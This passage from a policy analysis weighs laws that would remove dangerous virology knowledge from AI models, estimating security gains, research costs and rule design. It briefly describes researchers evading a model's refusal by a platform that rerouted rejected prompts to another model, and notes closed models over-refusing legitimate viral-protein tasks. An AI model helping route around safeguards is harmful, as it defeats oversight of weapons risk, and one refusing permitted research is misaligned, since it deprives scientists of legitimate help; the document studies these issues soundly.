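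After learning that the 2025 trial had found no overall benefit, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk under two possible results of a later trial. Their median was 0.7% if 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without models did, and 0.3% if there was still no large benefit. If removal canceled the whole fivefold benefit, it would lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A break-even calculation could start from that figure, but the figure is a guess based on a hypothetical trial.

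### Carrying out the laboratory work

Researchers disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A novice can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

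The trial supports this in part. More than half of the novices without AI models learned to keep human cells alive, more than the researchers had expected. But few participants in either group completed all three core tasks, even though the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both, but might have more than the trial's eight weeks.

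Automation could eventually reduce the need for skill. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, but concludes that laboratory automation hasn't yet brought the transformation some people anticipated. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals and fix some equipment failures, and its demonstrations didn't involve living cells or animals. If automated laboratories become easier to use, more people will be able to act on information from a model, and removing that information will do more for security.

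### Getting the same answers elsewhere

Removal gains little if an attacker can switch to another model. In the BioTIER tests, the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 (95.2%) of the 398 questions that models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that combining it with other models raised the total only to 388. A rule that bound every developer except DeepSeek would therefore put at most 19 of the 398 questions out of reach. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also open-weight, so even a worldwide rule couldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

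Users already switch models. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant proposal. It later found that the researchers were using a third-party platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic didn't disclose which model that was or whether it answered.

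BioTIER records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct or useful. An older model might list plausible causes of a failed experiment, while a stronger one finds the actual cause. When SecureBio's virologists and microbiologists spent about 22 hours questioning prerelease versions of GPT-5.5, one version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that hadn't yet been published. The scientists thought the model's refusals would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help experienced people plan research and find bottlenecks.

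Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between generations of models. Anthropic's 2025 models were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company no longer considers that sufficient for its current models. If the main danger now comes from skilled people using the strongest models, the availability of older models is weaker evidence that removal would be useless.

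If a closed model became the first to make a kind of attack feasible, removing the knowledge from closed models alone might delay attackers by about four months, until open-weight models caught up. Governments could use the time to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but that is little time to develop a vaccine. A rule that also covered new open-weight models could delay attackers for longer, although anyone with the missing data could use it to train the knowledge back in.

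Some developers of biological foundation models withhold parts of their tools to prevent misuse, but AI agents are getting better at reproducing published research. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that withholding a tool may offer less protection if agents can reconstruct it from limited public information.

### How lost research could make outbreaks worse

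Removal could also increase the harm from outbreaks. If vaccine designers and surveillance teams work more slowly without a model's help, a virus might spread further before anyone detects it, and a vaccine might arrive later. This would affect natural outbreaks, which removal can't prevent, as well as deliberate ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that for every 100 deaths expected from outbreaks, 90 would come from natural outbreaks and 10 from attacks. Removal that halved the deaths from attacks would reduce the total to 95. If slower research then made every outbreak 6% deadlier, the total would be

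95 × 1.06 ≈ 101,

and the rule would have cost lives overall. But an engineered virus could be much worse than a natural one. If attacks accounted for 90 of the 100 expected deaths, the same rule would reduce the total to about 58.

Nobody appears to have measured how much removal would slow work on vaccines or surveillance. There is better evidence that attackers and legitimate researchers want the same help. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could operate two specialized biology programs, one of which predicts how viruses might evade immunity. The agents could run both programs, though not reliably, so they might reduce the expertise needed by an attacker or by a small vaccine laboratory without a computational biologist. The leading closed models often refused the tasks that involved viral proteins.

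The harm from lost research also depends on several conditions. A vaccine designer must need the missing knowledge and have no good substitute for the model, and the resulting delay must matter in an outbreak. Most research projects never affect the course of an epidemic. The permissive models that help attackers get around removal would also help scientists, but perhaps less, since a scientist's employer may prohibit her from using them.

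## Estimating the cost of a removal mandate

Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of what a removal mandate would cost science. A rough estimate needs only a few inputs, such as the number of researchers affected and how much AI adds to their work. Some of these inputs are based on evidence and others are guesses, so the estimate is most useful for showing which guesses most affect the result.

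### Which past costs carry over

A removal mandate would not impose most of the security costs of the select agent rules, such as guards and alarms. But it would create similar paperwork if researchers needed a license to use an unfiltered model. If 10,000 specialists each spent 20 hours a year on applications and renewals, at $125 an hour, the paperwork would cost $25 million a year. Universities might also add their own checks, as many did for select agents.

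Vague boundaries would probably do harm again, as they did when officials halted flu surveillance and tuberculosis research. Scientists would have less to fear than they do under the grant rules, because they couldn't break a removal mandate by choosing the wrong experiment. Developers would face the penalties instead, so vagueness would mostly lead them to remove more knowledge from their models than the law requires.

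Licensing could repeat the uneven effects of export controls. A large university can hire someone to handle applications, but a small hospital laboratory may not be able to. A disease surveillance team in Uganda might not be eligible for an American license, even if it were the first to see a new virus. Some qualified people might not apply, just as collaboration with China fell after 2018 even among many scientists who weren't under investigation.

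The loss of scientific exchange applies only weakly to a removal mandate, because scientists would keep their journals, conferences and colleagues. They would lose only the exchange that happens through the model, such as learning of a useful idea from a neighboring field.

The select agent rules also provide a rough upper bound on what specialists might lose. Relative to the unregulated control, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7-fold, so a fixed budget bought only about 27% as many papers. If 10,000 specialists each did work worth $250,000 a year and lost 73% of it, the loss would be about $1.8 billion a year. The 1.5-fold increase for Ebola papers gives about $830 million. Neither number is a forecast, because the biodefense boom probably inflated both and removing knowledge from a model can't take away more than the model contributes. Removal could cut specialists' output by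 73% only if models had first multiplied that output by 3.7 and removal then made them useless to specialists.

### A formula for the yearly loss

For one group of researchers, the yearly loss is

N × V × g × s × (1 − r),

where

- N is the number of researchers
- V is the value of one researcher's work in a year, without AI
- g is the gain in output from a full model, as a share of V
- s is the share of that gain that depends on the removed knowledge
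- r is the share of the lost help that researchers recover from papers, other models or verified access.

The total is the sum over all groups. The formula compares a researcher who has a full model and produces V(1 + g) with one who has a filtered model. The second researcher keeps g(1 − s), the part of the gain that doesn't depend on the removed knowledge, and recovers a further gsr.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a virologist's work is worth $250,000 a year and an unfiltered model would add 20%, or $50,000. Half of that gain depends on knowledge that the mandate removes, so filtering reduces it by $25,000. She recovers 30% of this by reading papers and using other tools, which leaves a loss of $17,500. For 10,000 specialists like her, the loss is $175 million a year.

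Now take 200,000 researchers in adjoining fields, such as immunology and cell biology, with the same V, g and r. If only 3% of their gain depends on the removed knowledge, each loses $1,050 a year, and together they lose $210 million, more than the specialists. If the share is 0.5%, they lose $35 million. The two groups' losses are equal when

s = (10,000 × 0.5) ÷ 200,000 = 0.025.

So if removal takes away more than 2.5% of the gain in adjoining fields, most of the total loss falls on people the mandate was not aimed at. Few of them would notice, because at 3% a researcher loses 0.42% of a year's output, or about one working day. By comparison, the virologist loses 7%, or three and a half weeks.

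### How much AI adds to scientific output

Most of the evidence on g comes from counting papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They built a detector that recognizes the vocabulary of AI-written abstracts, and treated each scientist's first flagged paper as the start of their AI use. Compared with similar scientists who had no flagged papers, adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv.

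Dating adoption this way creates a problem, which Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) described in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of a scientist's *n* papers in a month is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which rises with *n*. Scientists therefore tend to "adopt" AI in busy months. The month before adoption, which serves as the baseline, can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a slow month. Output afterward looks high by comparison even if AI did nothing.

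Renault and colleagues checked this with flags that carried no information about AI. Their replication of the original method gave an average gain of about 43%. Flagging papers at random instead gave a gain of about 35%, and flagging abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%. Running the real detector on a period before ChatGPT still produced a gain of about 12%. They argue that this method can't establish an effect of AI on output, and leave open whether there is one.

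Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* with methods that avoid the problem. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in early 2022 and early 2024. It rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, but there was no control group. A more cautious method, which included later adopters among the controls, gave a gain of about 7%. They consider this a lower bound on the association. They don't claim that AI caused the gain, because scientists who were about to publish more may have been more likely to adopt it.

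These data end in mid-2024, and models have improved greatly since. The best evidence of a growing effect comes from outside biology. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) tracks 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. Those whose titles and abstracts showed signs of AI writing published 19% more peer-reviewed articles than matched colleagues in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average standing of their journals barely changed. However, only researchers who published after ChatGPT's release could show signs of AI writing, so the method may favor people who were becoming more productive anyway.

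Gains of this size don't stand out in biology as a whole. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Output in the life and health sciences jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but they attribute this mostly to recovery from a 2022 slowdown that COVID probably caused. Growth in computer science and physics sped up after 2022, which they associate with AI.

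Counting papers may also be the wrong way to measure g. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which faster work makes a researcher's time more valuable, so she polishes each paper less before starting the next, and the number of papers rises faster than their total value. Physics World reported that James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers and found that AI made individual scientists more productive while narrowing the range of topics that science as a whole pursues. A 20% increase in papers could easily mean only a 10% increase in useful knowledge.

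Time saved is another possible measure. In Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026), scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of this time on more research. If work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, output can rise by

40 ÷ 33 − 1 ≈ 0.21,

which is close to the 0.2 in the example. But the saving is self-reported, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the 637 respondents came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users. Of the people who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If a quarter of the seven hours goes to checking, g falls to about 0.15.

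The gain is probably smaller in laboratory biology, because experiments still take just as long and extra ideas don't help researchers who lack the time to test them. In the same survey, 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

A high estimate of g assumes that scientists make full use of current models. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios of this kind, based partly on about 207,000 research sessions. According to an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), the report estimates that AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. At the median, a researcher could finish about 1.6 times as many studies in the same time (1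 ÷ 0.62), so g would be about 0.6. At 52%, output would roughly double.

### How much of the gain depends on removed knowledge

No one has measured s, but records of how scientists use AI suggest that it is small in most fields. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that data analysis made up 34% of research sessions with Claude and 48% of those with its coding tool. A filtered model should still be able to fix a paragraph or a plotting script. Whether it could still help with reading is less clear, because a model has to know some virology to explain a virology paper well.

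For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use an AI agent, Claude Science, on their own tissue images. The biologists valued its help with plotting, finding cells of interest, and tasks they found tedious or couldn't do themselves. All ten checked its work by going back to images, and they used their own knowledge of the tissue to judge the results. A filter that removed only dangerous virology would take away little of this help.

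A cruder filter could do more damage. For example, spatial biologists may study how immune cells gather around a tumor, and the Deep Ignorance blocklist included "memory b cells", a type of immune cell. If a developer removed much of the text about these cells, the agent might still write the plotting code but choose the wrong markers to identify them. The value of s in adjoining fields therefore depends on both what the law requires and how well the developer filters.

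The filtering experiments can't be used to distinguish 0.5% from 3%. Differences of a point or two on their exams could often have been due to chance, and exam scores don't translate directly into research output.

A randomized trial of research output wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a trial gave some researchers in adjoining fields a full model and others a filtered one, and that output varied among researchers with a standard deviation of half the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.42%, the trial would need about

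2 × 7.85 × 0.5² ÷ 0.0042² ≈ 220,000

people in each group, which is more than the whole field contains in the example. (The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection.) Researchers could more feasibly collect thousands of real requests from these fields and count how often the filtered model gives a worse answer.

The value of one half for specialists is a guess. A virologist also uses AI to write, program and do statistics, so s should be well below 1, but a filter may remove the help that saves her the most time.

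The evidence on r is mixed. A virologist could recover a good deal by giving the model papers or switching to an unfiltered open-weight model. But under a universal mandate, the unfiltered models would gradually become outdated, and r would fall.

Verified access could raise r for people who qualify. If it raised specialists' average r from 0.3 to 0.7, their loss would fall from $175 million to $75 million, which would easily justify $25 million in paperwork. However, in Kusumegi and colleagues' original study, the largest gain in biology, 89%, was among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, who might find it hardest to get an American license. Much of their gain probably came from help with writing in English, which a filtered model could still provide.

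### Low, middle and high cases

The numbers of researchers are easier to check than most of the other inputs. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents in the United States. That count includes people who work on bacteria and toxins and excludes virologists who study unlisted viruses, but 10,000 specialists is probably the right order of magnitude. For adjoining fields, the study of American life scientists' ties to China covered 113,226 people in its two groups. It excluded everyone without a foreign co-author, so 200,000 is plausible for the United States alone. A worldwide estimate would need larger numbers for both specialists and researchers in adjoining fields.

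The $250,000 figure has no such support. It is meant to cover a researcher's salary, supplies, equipment and overhead, so using it assumes that research is worth what it costs. If every dollar of research returned five dollars to society, all the losses would be five times as large.

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each input. The last column shows the total loss when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

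| Input | Low-cost case | Middle case | High-cost case | Total when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists / researchers in adjoining fields (N) | 5,000 / 100,000 | 10,000 / 200,000 | 15,000 / 300,000 | $193–578 million |
| Value of a year's work (V) | $150,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $231–770 million |
| Gain from a full model (g) | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $135–1,155 million |
| Dependent share, specialists (s) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $280–490 million |
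| Dependent share, adjoining fields (s) | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.1 | $210–875 million |
| Share recovered (r) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | $165–495 million |
| **All inputs together** | **$5 million** | **$385 million** | **$11.3 billion** | |

The estimate depends most on the gain from AI. The low value for this gain is the cautious estimate of 7%, the middle value roughly matches the survey of time saved, and the high value comes from Anthropic's median scenario. An even lower value is defensible, since the critique by Renault and colleagues is consistent with a gain near zero in 2024. If the gain was that small, science would have lost almost nothing from removal at the time.

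The dependent share in adjoining fields comes next, and it matters much more than the dependent share among specialists. A study of what virologists lose would be easier and attract more attention, but it would narrow the estimate less.

The two extreme totals are unlikely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squared effects on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about $70 million to $2 billion a year. This range is no more reliable than the values in the table.

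The formula also leaves out some costs. Developers would have to build filters and perhaps train second models. Researchers could lose time to confident wrong answers. N also counts only researchers, so it excludes the students and clinicians who ask biology questions.

### What happens as models improve

With the other inputs fixed, the loss grows in proportion to g, the fraction AI adds to output. A mandate that costs $385 million a year when AI adds 20% to output would cost five times as much if AI doubled output.

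| Gain from a full model (g) | Total yearly loss | Share of specialists' potential output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | $135 million | 2% |
| 0.2 | $385 million | 6% |
| 0.6 | $1.2 billion | 13% |
| 1 | $1.9 billion | 18% |
| 15 | $29 billion | 33% |

The last column is g × s × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + g). As g grows, it approaches s × (1 − r), or 35% with these inputs, while the dollar loss grows without limit.

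The final row corresponds to the most dramatic of Anthropic's scenarios. With current capabilities, output in statistics and computer science would about double. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output would rise 15- or 16-fold, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary posted on a Korean programming forum. According to the summary, Anthropic's researchers present these as scenarios that rest on assumptions, not as forecasts.

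Biology is unlikely to get there soon, because laboratory work limits the gain, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. If a share *b* of a virologist's hours goes to physical work that AI can't speed up, her output can't rise above 1/*b* times its current level. If she spends half her time at the bench, even a perfect model could at most double her output, so g couldn't exceed 1. Automated laboratories would raise that limit.

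The dependent share, s, could rise or fall as models improve. A stronger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains, which would lower s and also weaken the security case for removal. In the protein models, however, the filtered versions fell further behind on viral proteins as they grew. Specialists may also hand over more of their difficult work, such as planning experiments, once models do it well. That would raise s, because planning an experiment on a virus requires more virology than correcting a paragraph about it.

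An estimate based on today's models would therefore tend to understate the cost of a law that lasts for years. If g rises in equal steps from 0.2 in the first year to 1 in the fifth, the five-year loss is about $5.8 billion, compared with $1.9 billion if g stays at 0.2.

### The break-even calculation

Next to the damage from a pandemic, these sums are small. If a mandate costs $385 million a year and a pandemic would do $10 trillion in damage, the mandate pays for itself when it lowers the yearly probability of that pandemic by

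$385 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0000385,

or about 1 in 26,000. At $70 million a year the required reduction is about 1 in 140,000, and at $2 billion it is 1 in 5,000.

In a survey by Parry and colleagues, the updated median forecast was a 0.2% chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028. If each such outbreak did $10 trillion in damage, a mandate would have to prevent about 2% of them to offset its estimated cost. But the survey counted any outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage or killed 100,000 people. At $1 trillion each, the mandate would have to prevent about 19%. The survey also included laboratory accidents, which removal would do little to prevent.

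The calculation can mislead because a required reduction of 1 in 26,000 sounds easy to achieve. The true reduction may be zero, if attackers can use other models or lack the laboratory skill to act on what they learn. No experiment could detect a change in probability this small, so supporters and opponents of removal can always disagree about whether the mandate meets the threshold. The same arithmetic would also justify almost any other precaution that costs a few hundred million dollars a year, including ones that would work better.

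Research losses and security gains should also be measured from the same baseline. Virologists using the best closed models already face refusals, so part of the $175 million may be a loss they already bear. Attackers face those refusals too. For closed models, the calculation should therefore count only the additional research lost and the additional security gained through removal. Open-weight models have fewer lasting safeguards, so removal would affect both research and security more.

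Lost research on vaccines, drugs and surveillance pulls in the opposite direction from the security gain. Let L be the yearly research loss, D the damage from a pandemic, P the yearly probability of a pandemic from any cause, and *h* the proportion by which slower research makes it worse. The mandate breaks even only if it lowers the yearly probability by at least

L/D + P × *h*.

Suppose P is 2%. In the middle case, specialists lose about 6% of their potential output. If that made a pandemic just 1% more damaging, the required reduction would be

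0.0000385 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00024,

or about 1 in 4,200, more than six times the earlier figure. (This works only if V values research at its cost. If V already included the lives that vaccines save, the second term would count them twice.)

With these inputs, the second term is about five times the first, so the result depends more on *h*, which nobody has measured, than on the research loss the formula was built to estimate. The result also assumes that natural and deliberate pandemics would do equal damage. If a deliberate one would do ten times as much damage, or $100 trillion, the required reduction falls to about 1 in 42,000.

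## Writing the rule: scope, exemptions and error limits

The wording of a removal mandate helps determine how many researchers lose something (N), how much of their gain from AI depends on the removed knowledge (s), how much of the lost help they can recover elsewhere (r), and how much worse a pandemic becomes when research slows (h). A drafter can't change what a virologist's work is worth or how much AI could add to it, but these four are most of the other inputs to the cost estimate.

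### Removal or a risk standard

A law can prescribe a method, such as filtering certain text out of training data, or it can set an acceptable level of risk and let developers decide how to reach it. Legislators have mostly avoided prescribing methods. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

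Under the risk standard in the July 2026 U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Faster vaccine research would therefore count in a model's favor. A rule that prescribed a filter would require the developer to delete the filtered text from the training data whatever its benefits.

The choice mainly affects r, because a risk standard would let a developer offer verified access to a single closed model. In the middle case, that access could cut specialists' yearly loss by more than half.

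A risk standard is hard to enforce. Nobody can measure a small change in the probability of a pandemic, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk. An inspector can check much more easily whether a developer ran a filter, but running one doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because filters can fail, as one of Anthropic's did.

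A law could also define the result as a test score. For example, it might require a model to score below a set limit on a confidential test of hazardous knowledge, whatever method the developer used. The government standards that Hashim and colleagues describe in the SAFE AI Act might take this form.

### How much knowledge to cover

The rule's breadth changes s and probably matters more than any other choice. The table uses the low, middle and high guesses for s from the cost estimate and keeps everything else at its middle value.

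| Breadth of the rule | s for specialists | s for adjoining fields | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of the gravest knowledge | 0.2 | 0.005 | $105 million |
| Middle case | 0.5 | 0.03 | $385 million |
| Whole fields, such as virology | 0.8 | 0.1 | $980 million |

The values matched to each kind of rule are guesses, but the direction is clear. A pathogen list could fall anywhere in this range, depending on whether developers removed every document naming a listed organism or only the dangerous ones.

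A short list may not achieve much, as Anthropic found with its narrowest filtering. A precise public list of the most dangerous knowledge would also be a useful guide for an attacker. The regulator could keep the details confidential, but then scientists couldn't tell whether a developer had removed more than the law required.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local judgment. They criticize dual-use research policies for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Their own data levels use the same phrase, which shows how hard it is to avoid. They acknowledge the problem and propose that an expert board turn the levels into objective rules that specify the virus families, types of data and quantities covered. This is easier for laboratory data than for text, because a regulator can count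 measurements of a virus, but it is much less obvious how to count the dangerous knowledge in a review article.

### Which models to cover

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models because users can strip out the other safeguards. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) says that if a developer plans to publish a model, the most robust safeguards are probably those applied before release. Afterward, nobody can monitor or control how people use it. Knowledge removed before release stays missing from every copy until someone adds it back.

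But Rivera also thinks filtering shouldn't be the main safeguard for biological models, especially those with open weights. Shortly after the genome model Evo was released, researchers trained it on viruses that its developers had excluded. Removal is therefore easiest to reverse in open-weight biological models, where it seems most needed. It would last longer if the missing data were hard to get, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive new data would make it safer to publish models openly. Such controls wouldn't help with papers that have been public for years.

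The choice of which models a rule covers mostly affects r. If the rule covered every model and lowered r from 0.3 to 0.1, the total loss would rise from $385 million to $495 million. If it covered only open-weight models, and researchers could use closed ones well enough to raise r to 0.7, the loss would fall to $165 million.

That lower figure assumes that closed models are good substitutes, but for some researchers they aren't. Rivera points out that scientists often need a model's weights to train it further on their own data or connect it to other software. Most academic groups also can't afford to run a controlled service for the tools they build, so they might have to choose between releasing a filtered model and releasing nothing. Closed tools can also lead to duplicated work, which the cost formula leaves out. After *Nature* published the protein model AlphaFold 3 without its code,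 a group of researchers protested that others might waste time recreating it. Scientists had already built an open version of its predecessor.

A rule could instead cover only powerful models. The simplest measure of power is the amount of computing used in training, but Rivera calls this a poor proxy for risk. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report any mainly biological model trained with more than 10²³ operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, used 1.38 × 10²³ and would have exceeded that threshold. RFDiffusion, which designs new proteins and may be more hazardous, used 2.14 × 10²⁰ and would have fallen well below it.

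The July FRONTIER text covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and neither of these tools would come close to that threshold. The text would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so if training becomes more efficient, a model with the same dangerous abilities could fall below it and not be covered.

Rivera prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These would exempt weak models that offer an attacker little, but they are hard to combine with data filtering because a developer has to choose the training data before there is a model to test. If the finished model exceeded the threshold, the developer might have to retrain it from scratch. Testing smaller versions first would reduce that risk, although small models can be a poor guide to large ones. Unlearning and separable parameters avoid the problem, but removal is less certain.

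### An exemption for public information

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, information that a model outputs does not count toward catastrophic risk if it is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, shows the same exclusion in California's law. Lawmakers added it by amendment, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It is unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion, because the announcement from Representative Lori Trahan that Targeted News Service carried on November 19 included only a summary of the bill, with the full text to follow.

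An exemption for public information makes sense under a risk standard, because a model adds little danger by repeating something anyone can look up. But a removal mandate with the same exemption could have almost no effect, since nearly everything a filter would remove is already public.

One possible reply is that a model's help can go beyond the information it learned. FRONTIER separately counts weapons "assistance that is not publicly available" as a catastrophic risk, and the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance". For example, a model may use only facts from public papers to work out why an experiment failed, but no paper contains the diagnosis, so the exemption might not cover that help.

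This reply works for a rule about what models do for users, but not for a rule about training data. A filter can't delete a diagnosis that nobody has written down, only the public papers from which the model learned to make one.

A drafter who wants removal would therefore need a narrower exemption, perhaps for textbooks, clinical guidelines and official vaccine documents. This would lower s in adjoining fields, where researchers are more likely to need general background than detailed virology methods. But a good textbook also helps a novice attacker, and people would dispute the line between a textbook and a laboratory manual.

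### An exemption for outbreaks

A removal mandate could copy the exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for restricted data, which covers any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This would mainly reduce h. In the earlier break-even example, cutting the extra damage from slower research from 1% to 0.5% would lower the required reduction in the yearly probability of a pandemic from 0.00024 to

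0.0000385 + 0.02 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00014.

Lifting a legal restriction doesn't restore a model's knowledge, so before the outbreak the developer would need to have ready either an unfiltered version or a virology module it could switch on. A law could require developers to maintain one of these and test it every year, which would add to their costs.

The exemption would also have to cover more than the outbreak pathogen. When a new virus appears, researchers know little about it and rely on work on its relatives, so lifting the restrictions for the whole virus family would be more useful, but it would also release more dangerous knowledge. The developer of a closed model could block that knowledge again when the outbreak ended, but anyone who had downloaded an open-weight version could keep it.

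### Limits on errors in both directions

A law could discourage both missed hazards and excessive removal by setting a minimum share of hazardous requests that a model must refuse or be unable to answer, and a maximum share of permitted requests that it may fail. The second limit would mainly benefit adjoining fields.

Error limits have to be achievable. If a law had required models to refuse at least 90% of hazardous questions and answer at least 90% of permitted ones, apparently none of the models in the July 2026 BioTIER results would have met both limits. With the refusal requirement lowered to 85%, xAI's Grok 4.7 would have passed in early October but failed a month later, a change that a single test before release would have missed.

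A law on removing knowledge from AI models would need to limit lost accuracy as well as mistaken refusals, with the loss measured against an unfiltered model or the developer's previous model. A model without virology knowledge might answer every permitted question but get many of them wrong. It could still get a perfect score on those questions in a test like BioTIER, which doesn't check whether answers are correct.

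The limits should also apply field by field, since an average can hide a large loss in virology, and that takes many questions. To estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 384

questions. Ten fields would need nearly 4,000, and specialists would have to write new ones regularly because developers could train on any that leaked.

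Someone other than the developer should run the tests. The July FRONTIER text would license independent verification organizations and require safeguards against conflicts of interest, but these organizations would check for catastrophic risk. One could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, while the listed grounds for revoking a license don't cover models that have become useless to researchers. Verifiers might therefore learn to favor caution, much as a developer would.

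Researchers also need advance notice of changes to safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5's score on permitted questions rose by almost 20 points in a week, and a fall of that size could stop a project halfway through. FRONTIER's July text gives developers 30 days after a significant change to their safety framework to publish a justification, which is too late to help researchers plan. Advance notice would raise r by giving researchers time to find another tool. Attackers could also use it to learn when a safeguard was about to loosen, so a developer might announce stricter filters in advance and looser ones only once they were in place. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

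A limit on failures places a burden on developers. A company that thought some permitted questions were dangerous could be legally required either to let its model answer them or to keep the model off the market.

### An appeal with a deadline

Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed response times and appeals to a neutral arbiter, based partly on experience with genetic privacy. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use people's genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. Researchers can already take some disputes with the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Health and Human Services to independent tribunals.

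An appeal could work well for a virologist whose account a developer has blocked. If she won, she would recover much of the help she had lost, and r would rise. In the middle case she loses $17,500 a year, so waiting 30 days for a decision would cost her about $1,400, and waiting six months would cost nearly $9,000.

Removal is harder to appeal because the developer may never have made a decision about her. It filtered the data once, for everyone, perhaps a year before she noticed the gap. Even if she won, the developer would have to retrain the model to fill the gap. Letting scientific societies challenge a filter before training begins would be more practical. They could examine a random sample of the documents it would remove from each field. A microbiologist would quickly notice that the Deep Ignorance blocklist included a routine laboratory enzyme.

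The law also has to specify what happens if the arbiter misses the deadline. Ruling for the researcher by default could lead an overloaded office to release dangerous knowledge by accident, while ruling against her would leave the deadline with little effect. One compromise is to decide late cases in the researcher's favor, except in the most dangerous category.

### Revision and expiry

The select agent rules show the risk of waiting for problems to become obvious. The order to single out the most dangerous agents came eight years after the 2002 law, which would be a very long delay in AI.

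The July FRONTIER text would require the regulator to review its rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and its thresholds at least every two years. California has less flexibility because lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers and replaced it with an annual report recommending changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this may work in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but that Congress can take years to update a law even when there is general agreement, so it wants a federal agency to be able to adjust coverage.

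That power could hurt science if the agency used it to broaden the rule suddenly, as happened with the NIH suspensions in 2025. A law could let the agency narrow the definition quickly but require public comment before broadening it. A newly discovered danger might then stay outside the rule for months, so the law would also have to include a temporary emergency power.

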